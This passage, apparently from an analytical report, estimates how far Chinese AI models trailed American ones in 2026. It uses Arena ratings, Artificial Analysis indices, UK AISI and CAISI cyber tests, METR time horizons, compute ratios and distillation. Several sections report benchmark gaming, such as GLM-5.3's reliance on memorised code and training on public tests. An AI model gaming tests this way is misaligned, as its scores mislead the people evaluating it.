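Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, as in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

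Arena's scale, like Epoch AI's, has an arbitrary zero, so expressing a gap between scores as a percentage has no useful meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4 percent, but Arena's predictions about votes would stay the same. The same calculation with CAISI's scores would give GPT-5.5 an equally meaningless 58 percent lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

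The points themselves do mean something. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56 percent of the time. That lead is small, and it was much larger in May 2023. GPT-4 then had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). With a 300-point lead, the American model would win about 85 percent of votes.

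Arena's results differ from CAISI's partly because of what Arena asks people to judge. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so voters are often choosing between two good answers. This also makes progress by American models look slow on Arena. The best American rating rose only 14 percent, from 1,322 in the spring of 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, while the industry went from GPT-4 to models that can work on their own for hours.

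Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives a lag in months. The American frontier gained 181 points in about 34 months, or 5.3 a month, so 39 points equal a little over seven months. Between February 2025 and March 2026 the frontier moved faster, from 1,405 to 1,503, and at that pace the gap equals about five months. The conversion is rough because Arena's ratings can drift as models join and leave, but it puts Stanford's 2.7 percent close to the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI found. The headlines disagreed mainly because one group of analysts reported months and the other reported a percentage of a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

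Stanford's report discusses other weaknesses in Arena. Companies have been able to test several versions of a model on the site before choosing one to publish, and training on extra Arena data improves a model's results there. Contamination and tuning for rankings aren't only Chinese problems. Meta was criticized in 2025 for entering specially adapted versions of Llama 4, and for possibly training on test data, which it disputed. A review of nine popular benchmarks found that 2 to 42 percent of questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark.

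### Bloomberg's 3 percent and the private tests

The other well-known percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the US lead at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year to mid-2026, with a fall from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 5 October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the analyst Robert Lea put the lead at 3 percent. That figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

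LiveBench's scale starts from a real zero, so a percentage gap makes more sense here than it does for Arena, but it is still a poor guide to the distance between two models near the top of a test. If the scores are percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 percent and Anthropic's missed 16.6 percent, so DeepSeek's missed about 14 percent more marks. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one Chinese model. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and China Daily reported that some other Chinese models scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis' index.

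In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its index based on tests with withheld questions or answers to 40 percent, so that companies couldn't train for them. Version 5 of the index, released in the autumn, raised the share to more than half. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the change. Most open-weight models are Chinese.

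Part of the explanation is probably that Chinese developers had been training on the public tests and so did worse on the private ones. The new version also has harder tests, which separate models that scored nearly the same on easier ones. The index also penalises invented answers. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate, or how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for the previous model. That measure accounts for only 5 percent of the new index, so even a rate of 51 percent lowers a model's score by only about two and a half points out of 100. Most of the extra nine points must have come from the other tests.

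Neither percentage points nor index points can be compared across versions of an index. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April 2026, but in July Artificial Analysis said that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 before June, so it must have changed the scale in between.

### Kimi K3 and the latest standings

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly a ranking can change. It launched on 16 July 2026 and entered at third place with 57 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). That put it behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59), and ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8 (56). On Arena, Kimi K3 beat both leaders at building web pages.

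Many commentators concluded that the American lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* acknowledged that newer American models could restore some of it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a report quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* that Kimi K3 had overturned the view that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, more cautiously estimated that a gap of six to nine months had narrowed to perhaps three to five.

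Other measures showed less of a break. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the best American models, but it covers only cyber skills and so gives no general score.

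By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place, The Korea Times reported. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. In early September Moonshot still ranked fifth among developers, ahead of Google.

Artificial Analysis' figures for the year show that the gap changed in jumps. The April row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the November row from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

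| Date in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| Mid-July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

A reporter looking at the index in mid-June would have written that China was falling back, and in mid-July that it had caught up. The 18-point gap in November is the largest, but it comes from the new version of the index, which began with a gap of 12 points. Only about six points can therefore reflect newer models, probably including Claude Fable 5.2.

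American and Chinese experts still interpret the scores differently. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily in October that the gap was two to three months, or about one generation of models. Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, he said, it was two to three years. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, criticizes Washington for repeatedly describing China as about to win, even though evaluations have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year. Qian argues that Americans do this because they also count China's strengths in areas such as electricity and talent.

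Zhang's estimate of two to three months is hard to support with a broad index. It fits the older Artificial Analysis scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but those came from tests on which Chinese models do relatively well. For the autumn, Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to what CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in June and to Epoch AI's average since 2023. Kimi K3's lag in July was a month or two shorter. About six months is therefore the best single estimate of China's lag in general ability. The lag is shorter on science and mathematics questions than on long programming tasks.

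## The lead on cyber tests and long tasks

Some evaluators measure the lag on one kind of work because the lag on a general index depends on how its tests are weighted. Narrower tests can also answer more practical questions. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know when models that anyone can download will be good enough to carry them out, and chemistry scores won't help with that. Most of these narrower comparisons cover either computer security or the length of task a model can finish.

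### The British institute's lag study

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each checking a specific skill. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 are for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

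The other tests used simulated company networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed. For both kinds of test, AISI looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

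| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the network, since it did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't the best of its time. The lag has still shrunk from the six to ten months that the institute's internal tests found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

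The four-month result is fairly solid, because GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, although it placed the model two months further behind in general ability.

The longer lag on the network is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, the model is weak at long tasks of any kind. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it gives this result less weight.

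The institute warned that its figures don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the jump closed models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. A Chinese developer that stayed four months behind the old trend would therefore match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, the same month scaling01 forecast from general scores.

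### Kimi K3 on the same network

In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after its launch. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven.

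The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, which earns full credit, on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on about 20.

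UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into months, but CAISI's earlier scores allow a rough estimate. Two weeks before, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38 percent. Kimi K3 scored below all three, so it hadn't reached the level of the April models. It scored above GLM-5.2, which CAISI ranks with Opus 4.6 from February. By this measure, Kimi K3 was roughly three to five months behind at launch. This estimate relies on scores that include partial credit, and the gap was much wider for completed attacks.

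Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The difference in average steps is better evidence, because every run contributes to it. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was also less certain than those of other models, because the institutes could run only some of their tests on it and based the score on ExploitBench alone.

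### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. It also says that cyber skills developed faster than Z.ai expected and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

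Evaluators outside China agree that the improvement was large. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's attack-code capability was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

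In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in November, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware gave the same figure for GLM-5.3 that month, probably based on this work. If so, the figure describes cyber skills and not general ability.

How far behind GLM-5.3 was at release depends on whether the six to seven months are counted back from November or from the model's announcement. Counting from November gives April or May, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new, and would imply a lag of only about four months at release. Counting from the announcement gives January or February, the time of Opus 4.6.

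Anthropic's tests support the shorter lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could produce a difference three times as large. On one of Anthropic's private benchmarks, GLM-5.3 solved four of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved none. Anthropic sells competing models and argues that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as formidable, although a near tie doesn't help Mythos Preview's reputation.

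Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3's scores overstate its ability. It completed three of 13 scenarios in tests by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Memorised code helps much less with new flaws than with known ones. Real attackers can use it too, so this finding matters more for comparing the two countries' research than for judging the danger.

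Epoch AI's index has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI built it from about 15 benchmarks and read many of the scores off AISI's published charts or took them from companies' own reports, so agreement between the index and AISI is weaker confirmation than it appears. The benchmarks also count success differently. Some allow one attempt, while one built by Anthropic counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would score 10 percent under the first rule and 57 percent under the second. This difference does no harm as long as each benchmark applies the same rule to every model.

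Some of the benchmarks are also close to saturated. Epoch AI thinks this is true of CyberGym, where Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the best score. On the harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 trails the American models even in Z.ai's own comparison, which eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Nearly all the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. There is no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, where the lag may be much shorter. The start-up AISLE says that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, so that claim doesn't prove the models are equally capable.

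No Chinese testing body seems to have published a comparable estimate of the cyber lag. The available Chinese figures come from developers, who have products to sell but still concede a gap. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot says Kimi K3 trails the best Anthropic and OpenAI models overall.

### Time horizons and Mozilla's estimate

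The best-known time horizons come from the research nonprofit METR, which measures them mainly on software work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers first measure how long human experts take on tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50 percent.

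Suppose a model completes eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. An S-shaped curve through those two points, on a scale where each doubling of length counts equally, crosses 50 percent at four hours. The model's horizon is therefore four hours at 50 percent reliability and one hour at 80 percent.

The horizon estimate depends heavily on the number of long tasks. If the same model had completed three of the 16-hour tasks instead of two, its horizon would be 5.6 hours. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. At that pace, one extra success equals seven weeks of progress.

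METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99 percent reliability, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The horizons at 50 and 80 percent have followed similar trends, so METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

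In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. When Mozilla launched the first edition in July, it said open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and put the performance gap at 3 percent. The estimate in months is more useful, and it is close to the four months Epoch AI found with a general index.

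A lag in months translates into a ratio of task lengths:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can (2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2). METR reported in November that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. The table shows what a follower could do at METR's doubling time and at the slower one that Mozilla calculated for closed models.

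| Lag | Follower's horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon, doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 11.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours | 12.7 hours |

Mozilla also calculated that open models were doubling their horizons every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. That forecast is doubtful because METR's newer doubling time for the frontier is 3.6 months, slightly shorter than Mozilla's figure for open models. At those rates, the gap would slowly grow.

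The two estimates may disagree partly because the older tests were too easy. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A test with too few hard tasks limits the leader's score before the follower's, so the follower appears to catch up. This may be part of why Mozilla's trend for closed models flattened, though the two estimates also cover different models and periods.

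### Token limits and test set-ups

The token limit on a test can change a model's score by more than the gap between the United States and China. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to calculate time horizons for cyber work, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase equals ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus measured. Lyptus also estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, so on average they could handle cyber tasks half as long.

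A shared token limit distorts the comparison only if some models make better use of extra tokens than others. AISI checked for this by repeating its narrow tests on all 96 of its tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

Runs with the same token limit can cost very different amounts, however. At list prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, someone could run DeepSeek's model 71 times. The extra attempts would more than make up for a lower success rate on a task the model sometimes completes, but they wouldn't help with a step it can never get past.

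The way evaluators set up each model can also favour one side. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI tested American models through cloud services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and says the developers' own services might give different results. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench rose from 21 percent in CAISI's report to 24 percent in the joint test two weeks later, a change more than a third as large as the eight-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

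### Open-weight models and Chinese models

AISI, Epoch AI's cyber index, Lyptus and Mozilla all compare open-weight models with closed ones, but news reports often present the result as China's lag behind the United States. The two gaps are similar because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But the American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines also release open-weight models, and Amazon joined them in December with Ergo.

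*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the two countries' open-weight models separately, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, matched a score from 177 days earlier. American open-weight models are therefore about three months behind Chinese ones, even though the best American models overall are ahead. The leading American developers haven't always kept their best models closed. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in 2024.

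Tests of open-weight models also miss closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If a closed Chinese model is ahead of the open ones, the lag of open-weight models overstates China's lag.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but a hosted version may have been available earlier. Kimi K3's weights were due 11 days after its launch, and GLM-5.3's two weeks after. The research firm RedMonk finds that these delays are growing and that commercial reasons increasingly explain them, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The first launch is the better date for measuring what Chinese developers can build, while the release of the weights marks when anyone can run a model without the developer's controls.

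Even that date is too early for most people, who lack the hardware to run the largest open models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. A company or criminal group with one server is therefore considerably further behind the frontier than the 4.4 months Mozilla estimated for models running in large data centres.

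## What lengthens or shortens the lead

American companies have many times more computing power than Chinese ones, but their models are usually only four to eight months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises an attempt to explain why the lead isn't longer by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls. IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the Americans should be about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

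### From a compute ratio to months

The conversion from chips to months works because the leader's compute keeps growing. Suppose it grows by a factor g every month, and the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower then has today what the leader had some months ago, and the number of months is

lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Compute here has to mean effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* notes that forecasters usually treat AI progress as a combination of the two.

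IFP's figures imply that g is 16^(1/13), or about 1.24, so effective compute grows about 24 percent a month and doubles every 3.25 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months, and a 6.5-month lag is two doublings. Chinese models are therefore about as good as one would expect if the American advantage were four-fold. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

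The answer depends heavily on which ratio goes into the formula.

| American advantage | What it compares | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | National computing power, lowest estimate | 7.5 months |
| 7-fold | National stocks at the end of 2026 | 9.1 months |
| 16-fold | Computing power of the top developers (IFP) | 13 months |
| 33-fold | Training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 16.4 months |

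A five-fold compute advantage would predict a lag close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. IFP's choice of 16 is defensible because models are trained by companies rather than countries, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Comparing single training runs predicts the lag poorly, though it sounds even more precise. Alibaba's best model of July 2025 was about three months behind the American frontier, not the 16 months that this comparison predicts.

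The lead may be shorter because a company can concentrate its chips on one training run. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) argues that export controls limit a whole industry more than they limit any one training run. American developers also need chips to serve their many customers and run experiments, so their chip advantage on a particular model can be smaller than their overall advantage.

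The growth rate matters as much as the ratio. A 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of 21 months if effective compute grew five-fold a year, but less than ten months if it grew 30-fold. The formula also assumes that both sides use the same algorithms at the same time. If Chinese developers learned of each new method months late, they would be more than 13 months behind, so the 13-month figure understates how far behind an isolated China would be.

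The measured lag is uncertain too. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. If the real lag is nine months, distillation and the other things that help Chinese developers would have to account for only four months.

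### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model has already done the compute-intensive part of the work. Developers now teach models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that work. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, the developer has to run 50 to get one useful example, while a stronger model may provide a worked solution on the first request. American companies spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation can therefore save imitators more compute than it used to.

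Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on coding. In September Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and decided which messages counted as distillation, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

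The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seemed comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out safety measures, ASIS International reported. Three US security agencies made their accusation on 8 September, naming six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. Beijing replied that the technique is common. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published in Shanghai in May, had made a similar argument, calling distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and objecting to treating it as theft.

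Distillation is a standard technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives several examples of authorised use, including companies that distil their own large models into smaller ones. It reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the Chinese companies had breached the American companies' terms of service, which is a violation of contract. Both governments therefore have a point, because companies can break a contract while using a common method. Few Chinese researchers think it is ethically wrong to train on American models, since American developers built those models from text they took freely from the internet.

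There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that distillation can work very well for a small model with a much stronger teacher, but not how much a large Chinese model gains from an American one that is only slightly better. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington made an estimate similar to IFP's, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

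ByteDance's experience is a partial test of whether distillation helps Chinese companies keep up. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that they must not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance is one of China's richest AI companies and has more chips than the start-ups, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to be the main reason. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two accounts of his motives. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

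Other evidence suggests that distillation plays a smaller role. Moonshot denies that it produced Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Graham Webster of Stanford says in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese models are "not excellent only because of distillation". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to the claim that China as a whole distils, since Anthropic's February report named only three of many developers. In November an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access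 to models.

IFP's figures imply that compute alone would put Chinese developers 13 months behind and that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months, which means nothing else has helped them on balance. If other factors did help, then either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or the lag without any American help would be longer than 13. The ChinaTalk article favors the second, but the first is at least as likely.

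### Other ways to keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with less compute to stay close to rivals with more. It can improve algorithms and data faster than they do, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could take it past the frontier. Each of the three narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than its rivals. An improvement that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a 16-fold advantage unchanged.

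Chinese developers have become more efficient. Chan described DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which cuts the computation and memory a model needs to process long texts, and a Moonshot design that can handle a million tokens at much lower cost. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Moonshot trained a reasoning model to run on low-precision numbers, which makes it faster and cheaper. But developers can't easily keep such methods to themselves. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method, and American companies can read the same papers. For efficiency to explain the whole difference between a 16-fold advantage and a four-fold one, Chinese developers would need to get four times as much out of each operation as the Americans do, and keep their methods secret. That is unlikely because American developers can run more experiments.

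Published research and open-weight models probably help Chinese developers more, because they have more to learn from others. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, on the Chinese blog FuneralAI, argues that open-weight releases have let every developer outside the leading closed companies build on the others' work, but still puts the best Chinese models of the summer a full generation behind Claude Fable 5. Copying also helps followers avoid ideas that don't work. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't shown that language models were promising.

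Followers also save money on training materials. American developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Sellers often offer the same materials to others months later at much lower prices. ChinaTalk calls all these benefits "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and also counts stolen secrets and ideas that spread by word of mouth.

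More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. Many of them work for American companies, so China doesn't get the full benefit of this talent, but 80,000 Hours says that more and more are staying in China. Talented staff could explain why Chinese developers match American ones in using compute efficiently, but they would have to be much better than the Americans to explain the missing 6.5 months.

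Rented chips can't explain those months either, because IFP's ratio already includes them. If losing them cut Chinese developers' computing power by a quarter, the American advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 21-fold, and the formula's 13 months would become 14.3. Losing a third would add 1.9 months to the 13.

### The restrictions of late 2026

In November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies getting round the existing rules through data centres in third countries. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's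 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The four Chinese engineers who took suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 had rented about 300 servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, about three times the new limit.

The rule covers several obvious workarounds. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator has to count together linked data centres that share work, and that the limit applies even if a middleman rents the chips. Chips already installed can need authorisation if their use changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exemption for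 American companies.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November, but some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide case by case. A legal challenge is also possible. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it.

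American developers had already made their models harder to distil. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning their models produce before an answer, and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses because they look like distillation. It says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers succeeded in recovering hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

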